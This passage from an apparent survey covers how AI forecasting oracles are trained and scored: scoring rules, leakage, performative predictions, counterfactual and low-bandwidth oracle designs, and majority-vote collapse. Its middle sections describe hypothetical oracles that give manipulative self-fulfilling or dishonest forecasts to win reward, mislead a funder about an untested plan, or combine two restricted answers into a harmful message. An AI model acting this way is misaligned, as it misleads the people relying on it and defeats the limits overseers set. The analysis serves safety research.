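Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model makes 16 forecasts that vary slightly around 0.7. Their Brier scores differ about 2.3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as they do if it happens, because a small change in a forecast changes the squared error more when the forecast is far from the outcome. A proper scoring rule relies on this imbalance. The event happens more often than not, but the model gets a stronger training signal each time it doesn't, and the two effects balance at a forecast of 0.7.

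Dividing by the spread makes both lessons equally strong. Out of 100 such events, the 30 failures now count as only about 13, so training pulls the forecasts towards 70 ÷ (70 + 13), or about 84%. As the forecasts rise, the division removes a larger imbalance, and the value they are pulled towards rises too. When the forecasts reach 80%, training pulls them towards about 90%.

With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. The proof covers only how a model reports probabilities from fixed evidence, and assumes a very large group of attempts. In the experiments with a logarithmic reward, though, the model's Brier score was worse with the division (0.779) than without it (0.687). The accuracy of its top choice did not differ significantly, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

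### Proper scoring rules can still train different forecasters

Under every proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, but the rules penalise particular mistakes differently. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five of these rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each rule on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. They used neither the division nor any limit on how far the model could move from its starting point.

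The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | Average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
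| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 points |

About 28.5% of the test events happened. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 28.5% would have scored 0.204, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over that strategy.

The models trained with the logarithmic and Brier rewards got almost the same overall score, but for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues estimate that the Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained model's had less random variation. Since averaging reduces random variation, the Brier-trained model might suit someone who can average many forecasts, and the log-trained model someone who acts on a single one.

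Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per reward, and in repeated runs, small differences between the logarithmic and Brier scores could change. The models also used different amounts of computing, because their answers ranged from about 360 tokens (pieces of text) with the spherical reward to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8). The results are better evidence that the choice of rule matters than that any one rule is best.

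The logarithmic score needs extra care because its penalty has no limit. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Ye and colleagues therefore capped the penalty in their logarithmic runs by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. They show that this makes the score slightly improper. If an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance, reporting zero earns the same penalty as reporting honestly when the event happens, and a slightly better score when it doesn't.

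### Hiding the future from the oracle

Training on past events works only if the oracle has no access to the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes leakage through the evidence supplied with a question from leakage through the model's original training text. For example, a search engine might return an article published after the forecast date, or the training text might include the result of the election being forecast.

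Both problems have misled researchers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes claims from 2024 that language models were close to the best human forecasters. Later checks found that some of the tests included events that happened before the models' training data ended, and some searches had returned documents written after the outcome. Other studies had too few questions to support their conclusions.

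Leakage does more harm in training than in a test. An oracle that finds the result in a misdated article gets an excellent score, so training would teach it to look for leaks, which won't exist when somebody asks about the actual future.

Ye and colleagues checked article dates when the model searched and again when it opened an article, and removed questions where the evidence already revealed the outcome. The dates came from the articles' own data or, if no date was given there, from the time of collection. These precautions reduce the risk that the model sees the outcome before predicting it, but an article with the wrong date can still get through.

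Ensuring that a model can't simply recall the outcomes also limits the supply of questions. A model trained on everything published up to last month has only a month of unseen events to practise on. Lee and colleagues suggest using older events that the model remembers poorly, or inventing alternative events, but invented events have no real outcomes to score predictions against.

### One outcome per question

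Checking a mathematical answer gives the same result every time, but a 70% forecast is scored against a single outcome, which may favour a worse forecast. Suppose an event's true probability is 70%, and one forecaster reports 70% while another reports 60%. Three times in ten the event won't happen, and the forecaster who reported 60% will get the better score.

The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, while the difference between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions. It would take about 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to explain why forecasting needs so much data.

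Many questions aren't independent of each other either. Of the 1,499 that Bosse and colleagues generated, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one ceasefire could have decided many of them at once. Still, good and bad luck tend to cancel out over enough varied questions, as a judge's random errors do.

### Deciding what happened

Someone has to decide whether the predicted event happened. Question 2 asks whether a country will be in recession at the end of next year. One common definition requires two consecutive quarters of falling output, while some countries leave the decision to a committee of economists. The two can disagree, and statisticians may revise the figures months later. Unless the question specifies a definition and a source, a good forecast can lose reward because the scorer used different ones.

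Writing questions carefully takes a lot of work, so Bosse and colleagues automated it. AI agents with web access proposed questions from news articles and company reports, and other agents rejected any that looked ambiguous or hard to resolve. Of 14,073 draft questions, 1,499 remained after this filtering and the removal of duplicates. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the remaining questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

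Three AI agents later looked up each outcome, and a different model broke ties. An expert then checked a random sample of 100 by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes per question, and found four errors. Two outcomes were the wrong way round, and two questions should have had no outcome because their named sources didn't contain the data. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

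Random errors of this kind add noise to the reward. If 2% of recorded outcomes were reversed at random, events with a 99% chance of happening would be recorded as happening about 97% of the time, and an oracle would learn to answer 97%. Systematic errors are worse. For example, one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. An official database was the reliable source, but the agents relied on the absence of news reports and got the answer wrong.

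The record of an outcome can depend on somebody's opinion, even though the outcome itself doesn't. An oracle could learn that its scorers tend to miss obscure events, and would then score higher by predicting "no" for those events. This is the same problem as the human simulator, with an AI agent in place of the human.

### Questions that resolve soon

Training favours questions that resolve quickly. Half of AlphaBet's training forecasts came within 8 days of the event's closing date, and half of its test forecasts within 6 days. Turtel and colleagues used questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast. An oracle can become very good at predicting next week's events without learning much about slower changes. Nobody can collect scores for events decades away in time to train on them.

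Using only questions that have already resolved can also distort the probabilities. Suppose a set of questions asks whether certain laws will pass before 2030. Each can resolve as "yes" as soon as the law passes, but none can resolve as "no" until 2030 unless something rules the law out earlier. If a developer collects the resolved questions in 2027, nearly all the outcomes will be "yes", and an oracle trained on them will greatly overestimate the chance that a law passes. Developers can avoid this by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, but that again favours questions with short deadlines.

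Scoring by outcome also covers some subjects better than others. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Polymarket's questions reflect what its users find interesting, and that their archive contains only English-language news. For Question 3, most compounds never reach the clinical trial needed to score a forecast.

### How the best systems compare with people

On ordinary questions about the near future, the best AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters. Progress has been quick. When ForecastBench, a regularly updated test, compared models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, an earlier round gave the people a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

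The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. However, the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, adds that the superforecasters' overall score gives 57 questions from prediction platforms the same weight as 521 questions generated from data series.

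People and AI systems answered the same 99 questions in a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in early 2026. The combined forecasts of ten leading bots scored 1.25 points below those of ten professional forecasters, a difference well within the margin of error. The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

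In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

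We can't tell from these results how much training on outcomes contributed, because many of the leading systems also combine models from several companies with search tools, and Cassi's also breaks each question into smaller ones before forecasting. But outcomes can still be used to score an oracle after it surpasses the people who would otherwise have judged it.

Conditional questions are harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how an election victory for the Democrats would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Tests about a year earlier had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute believed the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

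Conditional questions are also harder to score, because a forecast can be checked only if its condition comes true. In Question 4, when a funder pays for only one of the two research plans, the forecast for the other plan can't be scored.

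## What if people act on the answer, or the outcome is decades away?

Scoring a forecast against the outcome works best when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a published forecast that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result.

Suppose that publishing a 50% forecast of a bank run would make the chance of one 50%, while publishing a 99% forecast would frighten enough customers to make it 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the 99% forecast. Training for the best score would therefore favour an oracle that gives the 99% forecast and so makes the bank run more likely. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out, even a system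 that only makes predictions may in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

### Scoring rules when forecasts have effects

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They give a formula for how customers might react to a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting those forecasts and a forecast of 100% through the formula gives these scores:

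| Published chance of a bank run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The 100% forecast gets the best score even though it is inaccurate. Exaggerating adds a little error, but it also makes the bank run more certain, which raises the score more than the error lowers it.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report gets the best expected score), there are situations in which an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only accurate one. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a rule can be designed to bring the best report arbitrarily close to accurate, but it penalises the same mistake much more heavily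 at some probabilities than at others. If a 10-point change in the forecast moves the real probability by up to 5 points, their rule for keeping errors below about 0.7 points penalises a small mistake roughly 360 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

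Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

If the forecasts are public, reinforcement learning can reward them for influencing events as well as for being accurate. A developer can instead train the system by treating each outcome as fixed and nudging the forecast towards it. In the bank example, an oracle that started above 60% would then drift to 90%, and one that started below 60% would drift to 10%. Both would end up accurate, but the starting point would determine whether the bank probably fails. AlphaBet avoided this problem in training because it forecast events that were already over.

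*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes never using the effects of a system's published predictions to train it or to choose between versions of it. If several self-consistent forecasts remain, a separate part of the system picks one using explicit criteria that people can audit, though someone still has to decide which future to prefer.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

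The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes the forecast's influence from the cases that earn a reward. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about something a computer can look up later, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, with a probability of, say, 1%.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
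4. If the draw does not hide the answer, the episode ends immediately with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

reward = I × score

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. A hidden answer can't influence investors, so the proper scoring rule works normally again. The oracle doesn't know in advance which answers will stay hidden, so it earns most by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer.

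Scoring only the hidden answers produces few scores. At a 1% rate, 100 questions yield one score on average, so collecting outcomes for as many events as AlphaBet trained on would take about 100,000 live questions. The questioner also gets no answer when the draw hides it, and may be tempted to ask again. A reader of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its later answers will stay hidden too. Armstrong replied that the chance of this shrinks with every repetition (at a 1% rate, three hidden answers in a row would happen once in a million tries) and that the oracle would be describing a world with a very frustrated questioner. He preferred to hide answers less often and forbid asking again, but hiding fewer answers makes scores even rarer.

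*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) places the hidden episodes, in which nobody reads the answer, only inside the world model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. People can therefore read every real answer, but the answers are only as good as the model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads them.

A more basic objection, made in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), is that the answer assumes nobody will read it, which is false once somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows the size of the problem in a simple case. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction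 of 6. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate for that company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

How much this matters depends on the question. Publishing an answer about an asteroid's path will not change the path, so the outcome is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. For warnings, people may want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. A city that asks where its next flood will do the most damage wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, so that it can act to keep the forecast from coming true. But an investor who wants to know what the market will do after everybody has read the forecast needs a self-consistent answer, and there may be several. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* describes choosing among them as an act, and the counterfactual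 design was meant to avoid such acts.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can write. The developers list answers they consider safe, and the oracle picks one. People act on the answer, the developers score it after a fixed period, and the episode ends. If the question is which of 100 stocks will do best over the next week, the reward could run from 1 for picking the best performer to 0 for picking the worst.

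The oracle can still influence events. If it names an obscure stock, its readers might buy that stock and turn a poor choice into a good one, so asking it to pick stocks is risky unless its readers have little money. The design is best suited to questions where naming an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

This design can also score advice by comparing it with a random choice, as suggested earlier for Question 4. In *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong imagines a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder backs both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen team for a year, then judges which did better.

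If the funder judges accurately, a team that is better than 90% of the others will beat a random opponent about 90% of the time, so the oracle's average reward for naming it is about 0.9. The oracle therefore maximises its expected reward by naming the best team. However, random comparisons are poor at separating the top teams. A team better than 99% of the field wins 99 comparisons in 100 and the best team wins all of them, so telling the two apart takes hundreds of comparisons, each of which means funding two teams for a year.

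The funder still makes the final judgment, so an oracle could learn which teams will look impressive after twelve months, even if a slower project would have been more valuable after ten years. If people know that the oracle chose team A, the team might also attract better staff or the funder might think more highly of it, so it would help to conceal the oracle's choice. For a counterfactual oracle, Armstrong suggests that the funder commit to funding two random teams whenever the answer stays hidden, and ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others.

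The list's safety depends on asking one question at a time. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers and developers who trust only messages chosen from 32 possibilities. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. But if the developers can score only the combined answer, the oracles could each contribute half of a harmful message that neither could have sent alone.

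### More than one oracle

Hiding one oracle's answer does little to keep forecasts from affecting the outcome if people can read another oracle's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast but takes into account that people will read the other's.

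Suppose people react in the same way to either oracle's forecast of the fictional company's profit, and the oracles take turns predicting the profit that will follow the other's latest forecast. If one publishes 6, the other predicts 7.8. If people read 7.8, the profit will be 8.88, so the first oracle predicts 8.88, and the next forecasts are about 9.5 and 9.9. The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that hiding the answers was supposed to rule out. This example has only one such forecast, but when there are several, the exchange between the oracles may determine which one comes true. Asking a single oracle again in different words can have a similar effect.

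Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to forbid asking a second oracle a question whose answer the first draw has hidden. One laboratory could follow this rule, but it would be hard to enforce across competing companies. Rubi and Johannes consider having the oracle describe a world in which nobody can build oracles. They don't know how to train this, since no real outcomes come from such a world, and the forecasts would be less useful the more that world differed from ours. Rubi and Johannes also suggest replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a much simpler one that always gives a fixed set of probabilities. This keeps that world close to the real one, but somebody has to choose the probabilities.

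### A reward does not settle what the system learns

Training on past events guarantees that no forecast affected its outcome, but the training data then contain no examples of how to behave when a forecast can have an effect. Rubi and Johannes point out that very different oracles would get the same scores in training. One might report its honest estimate and ignore its own influence, while another might report whatever gives the best expected score, including forecasts that score well because they change events.

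For example, suppose announcing a forecast of 80% would make the true probability 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. The score-seeking oracle would announce 80% because that gives a better expected Brier score (0.16 instead of 0.21). The honest one would have no reason to favour either. The same difficulty arises with the direct translator and the human simulator, which also behave identically until a case comes up that was missing from training.

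Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting. Both oracles have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-seeking one also has to work out how to exploit them, and this extra calculation does not raise its score in training. Still, Rubi and Johannes had no way to guarantee honest reporting.

An oracle might also learn to maximize its accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive. It could then give a worse answer today if that led people to ask easier questions tomorrow. When a reader of *Oracle paper* asked why an oracle wouldn't plan ahead like this, Armstrong replied that the developers define the reward, so they can limit it to a single episode. Training would then not reward planning ahead, but the trained system might still do it.

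### Scoring the advice that nobody followed

Some forecasts cannot be accurate once people respond to them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. So a forecast above 50% prevents the cases it predicts, and a forecast of 50% or less makes many cases certain.

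The oracle can solve this by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. But nobody can score the forecast for the option the government rejects, and an oracle can exploit this.

Suppose plan A in Question 4 has a 50% chance of success, plan B has a 25% chance, and the funder backs whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle is honest, the funder backs A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the oracle reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the funder backs B and the expected score improves to about 0.19, because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody carries out plan A, so nobody discovers that its forecast was wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot, in general, guarantee accurate forecasts when the forecasts influence which action people take.

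One solution is to choose the plan at random some of the time. Suppose the funder backs the plan with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. The funder also has to divide each score by the probability of having chosen that plan, so the score for a plan with a one-in-ten chance is multiplied by ten when that plan is chosen. Without this weighting, there is still an incentive to lie, because the false forecast goes untested 90% of the time. The table gives the expected Brier score in each case.

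| How the funder chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | Reporting 20% for plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Always back the higher forecast | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Back it nine times in ten, ordinary score | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Back it nine times in ten, weighted score | 0.44 | 0.53 |

With weighting, the average score is the sum of what both forecasts would have scored, whichever plan the funder favours, so lying about plan A now lowers the average score. But the funder must back the apparently worse plan one time in ten, and the large weights make individual scores noisier. If the funder tries the other plan only one time in a thousand, each result from that plan must be weighted by a thousand.

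Boeken and colleagues also propose subtracting the part of the score that comes from the outcome's unpredictability, so that the system gains nothing by steering people towards a predictable option. Estimating this part requires at least two results from the same action, so it is possible for a drug trial with many patients but not for a research plan that a funder carries out once.

A third option is to reward the oracle for how well the chosen plan turns out. This removes the incentive to steer the funder towards the worse plan, but it doesn't by itself require accurate probabilities, since any forecasts that lead to the right choice earn the same reward. All three methods need somebody to decide whether the plan succeeded. A death rate is fairly easy to record, but the value of a research result may remain a matter of opinion.

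### Rewards from later forecasts

Randomisation doesn't help when the outcome is decades away, but a developer could score today's answer against a later forecast. Suppose experts forecast a 30% chance that a sea wall will fail by 2060, and the oracle's forecast is 45%. A year later, the experts use new measurements to revise their forecast to 40%. The squared difference from the new forecast is 0.01 for the experts' old forecast and 0.0025 for the oracle's, so the oracle could receive a reward of 0.0075, the first figure minus the second.

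Scoring the oracle against the experts' forecast a year later can reward honesty, because a good forecast shouldn't move in a predictable direction. If the experts could tell that their estimate would rise to 40%, they should have said 40% already. The oracle therefore does best by reporting its honest estimate if it expects next year's experts to be accurate, but by predicting their mistake if it expects them to repeat one. The developer can score each year's forecast against the next, but can't check any of them against the actual outcome until 2060. The experts also must not see the oracle's answer before making their new forecast, since they might adopt it and give the oracle a perfect score.

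Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) rewards arguments for changing a prediction of what a person will believe. It trains two models, a predictor and an adversary. For the sea wall, training might go like this:

1. The predictor estimates that a person who has heard all the arguments will give the wall a 40% chance of failing.
2. The adversary looks for an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that figure. It finds a report of weak soil, which moves the prediction to 70%, and earns a reward for the 30-point change.
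3. The adversary then finds that engineers have since reinforced the soil, which moves the prediction back to 55%.
4. The exchange continues until no new argument changes the prediction. The developers train the predictor to give the final figure from the start, then discard the adversary.

The adversary is like a trader who buys shares at 40 cents, publishes the soil report and sells them at 70 cents. Once the price stops moving, nobody can profit from publishing another argument. Hubinger says the adversary must care only about the reward for its next argument. Otherwise it could release information gradually to collect more reward over time. For questions without a yes-or-no answer, the predictor can learn to write the answer that the person would eventually give.

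This method needs no outcome, so it can cover questions about the distant future and even Question 5. But it trains the predictor to report the opinion a person will eventually settle on, and that opinion can be false. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince people more than true ones, and suggests that the adversary could cross-examine earlier versions of itself to expose lies.

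A commenter on the post argued that the judge also has a harder task in market making than in debate, because the judge has to reach the right conclusion instead of only picking the better argument. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. Two debaters can halve the disputed part of the list at each step and reach a single addition in about ten steps. Market making would need around a thousand steps, because the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's claim about half the list. Letting the adversary quote the predictor's answers to smaller sums would shorten the process, but few questions about policy or ethics divide so neatly into smaller ones.

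A developer could also replace the person with more AI models. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models act as traders that present evidence and update a shared probability until it converges. This is much faster than consulting people, but the final probability reflects the models' collective belief, and if no outcome ever arrives to check it, the reward is only as accurate as that belief.

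## Can agreement stand in for truth?

A developer who has no answer key, no later outcome to check against and no trustworthy judge can still ask the system the same question sixteen times and see whether its answers match. This check is quick, takes little effort and works even on questions that no person can judge. Agreement is also some evidence of truth, because independent attempts at a hard calculation rarely arrive at the same wrong number. But training on this signal rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right, so a system can learn to give the same answer more often without becoming more accurate.

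### Rewarding the most common answer

In majority-vote training, the system writes a group of answers to a question, and each answer earns

reward = 1 if it matches the most common answer in the group, and 0 otherwise

The rest of the procedure can be the same as DeepSeek's, with the vote in place of the answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Suppose the system currently gives the majority answer with probability p. If it adapted fully to one round of votes, the new probability would be

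new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. Here β sets the penalty for moving away from current behaviour, so a smaller β allows larger changes. At β = 1, a wrong answer that the system gives 60% of the time rises to 80% after one update, 92% after two and 97% after three.

Real training takes one small step per round, so each round moves the system only part of the way. He et al. prove that training still ends in complete certainty, as long as the majority answer never changes and every step makes that answer more likely. They call this sharpening, because the system's initially most likely answer gradually becomes its only answer.

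Sharpening can improve accuracy. Suppose the system's most common answer is right on 70 questions out of 100, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30 questions, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time. Its accuracy on a single try is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. Complete sharpening raises this to 70%. That helps anyone who asks only once, although asking the untrained system many times and taking the most common answer would also give 70%. On the 30 questions where the most common answer was wrong, the system's chance of being right falls from 20% to zero.

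Some developers skip the vote and reward the model for its confidence in its own response. One such reward is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. This product shrinks as the response gets longer, from 0.35 for ten tokens at 90% each to less than 0.0001 for a hundred, so the model trained by He and colleagues learned to write very short answers. With two other confidence rewards, both based on the model's average uncertainty per token, it learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

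### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training with the answer key on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The researchers tuned four training settings across five kinds of reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

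The model was also trained on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its top answer was right. In the other three, the top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Luck may decide which answer becomes the favourite. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which two answers start out almost equally likely in *The Race Is Decided Early!*. Each vote uses only a few samples, so the less likely answer sometimes wins an early round, and the update then makes it more likely to win the next. In one simulated example, the initially less likely answer eventually won 30% of the time. In their experiments, 1,792 questions reached a point where one answer had 95% probability, and no other answer overtook it with further training. Two training runs that differ only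 in their random samples could therefore lead the same oracle to give different answers with near certainty.

He and colleagues also found that models that lasted longer before collapsing gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, so a short trial run could help a developer choose which model to train. They say this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from the answer key, so identifying collapse by that definition requires the key.

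Results were steadier when the model checked its own work on a puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model tried to exploit its own checking at around step 200, but the checks then became more reliable and its true performance kept rising. A model can judge its own arithmetic competently, but most of the hard questions for an oracle lack such an easy check.

### Why wrong votes can still help

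The sharpening theorem applies to one question at a time, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. He et al. found that, because of this sharing, training that mostly rewards wrong answers to some questions can improve answers to others. They trained their model separately on each of six problems, most of which had a wrong answer as the highest-rewarded one, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. In another run, the model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and it still improved on competition problems.

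Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update adds up the contributions of many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself. The damage depends on whether the wrong votes in a batch push the weights in the same direction.

Suppose a batch has 100 problems, with 70 correct votes and 30 wrong ones. Each correct vote pushes one unit in the same useful direction, and each wrong vote pushes one unit in its own random direction. The correct votes add up to 70 units, while the wrong ones mostly cancel, leaving about √30, or 5.5 units. If the wrong votes all pushed in the same direction, they would add up to 30 units.

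Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the update from each reward with the update from the true answers. On their measure, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction on average, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the reward pushes the model away from the right answers. Sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Match with the answer-key update |
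|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key with random mistakes | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key with mistakes that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key with more mistakes that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length-based mistakes marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. Random mistakes at the same error rate only made the update smaller, while the length-based ones made it nearly useless.

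The effect also appeared in training. Before majority-vote training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard held-out test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling would change by chance. Training with the answer key still produced a better model, raising the share of 500 test problems with a correct majority from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voting. Wilson and colleagues trained only this model, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

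The model's mistakes in mathematics cancelled out because they were mostly specific to each problem. An oracle's mistakes on other subjects may recur across questions. If it had learned physics from nineteenth-century textbooks, its votes would repeatedly favour the aether on questions about light. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worst where misconceptions are widely shared.

Another model's vote can help correct errors that only one model makes. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained two models together and rewarded each for matching the other's majority answer. Performance improved by 3.0% to 7.9% on average across seven sets of test questions. Models from different families shared fewer mistakes than models from the same family, and they kept disagreeing for longer, which gave each more chances to correct the other. This training can't correct a mistake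 that both models make, and models from different companies may well have learned the same misconceptions from the same books and websites.

### Why training on more problems can cause collapse

More training data can hurt when the training signal comes from majority voting, though it usually helps otherwise. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 or fewer and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. In three repeats of the smaller runs, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

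Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race between two kinds of weights. Suppose a system is learning to answer true-or-false questions. Some weights affect only one question, and training adjusts them only when that question comes up. Other weights make "true" more likely on every question, and training adjusts them all the time. If the system happens to lean slightly towards "true", more of the votes are "true", which strengthens the lean.

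A question becomes safe from this once the system is confident enough in its answer. With three votes per question, Ding's model puts that point at about 79% confidence. Adding questions means that each one comes up less often and takes longer to become safe, which gives the shared lean more time to grow. The system collapses if the number of questions exceeds roughly

critical number = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

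Here δ is the size of the initial lean, λ is how strongly the shared weights affect each answer, and G measures how undecided the system is at the start. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter of its value. In one set of simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of questions and the critical number was about 536. Well above the critical number, the system ended up giving the same answer to every question. Its majority-vote reward rose to almost 1, while its accuracy fell to 50%.

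Ding then trained a small network to tell whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version with no weight that could favour one answer on every question never collapsed, and adding such a weight brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted individual results poorly. Its best forecasts of whether a network would collapse were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer everywhere, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

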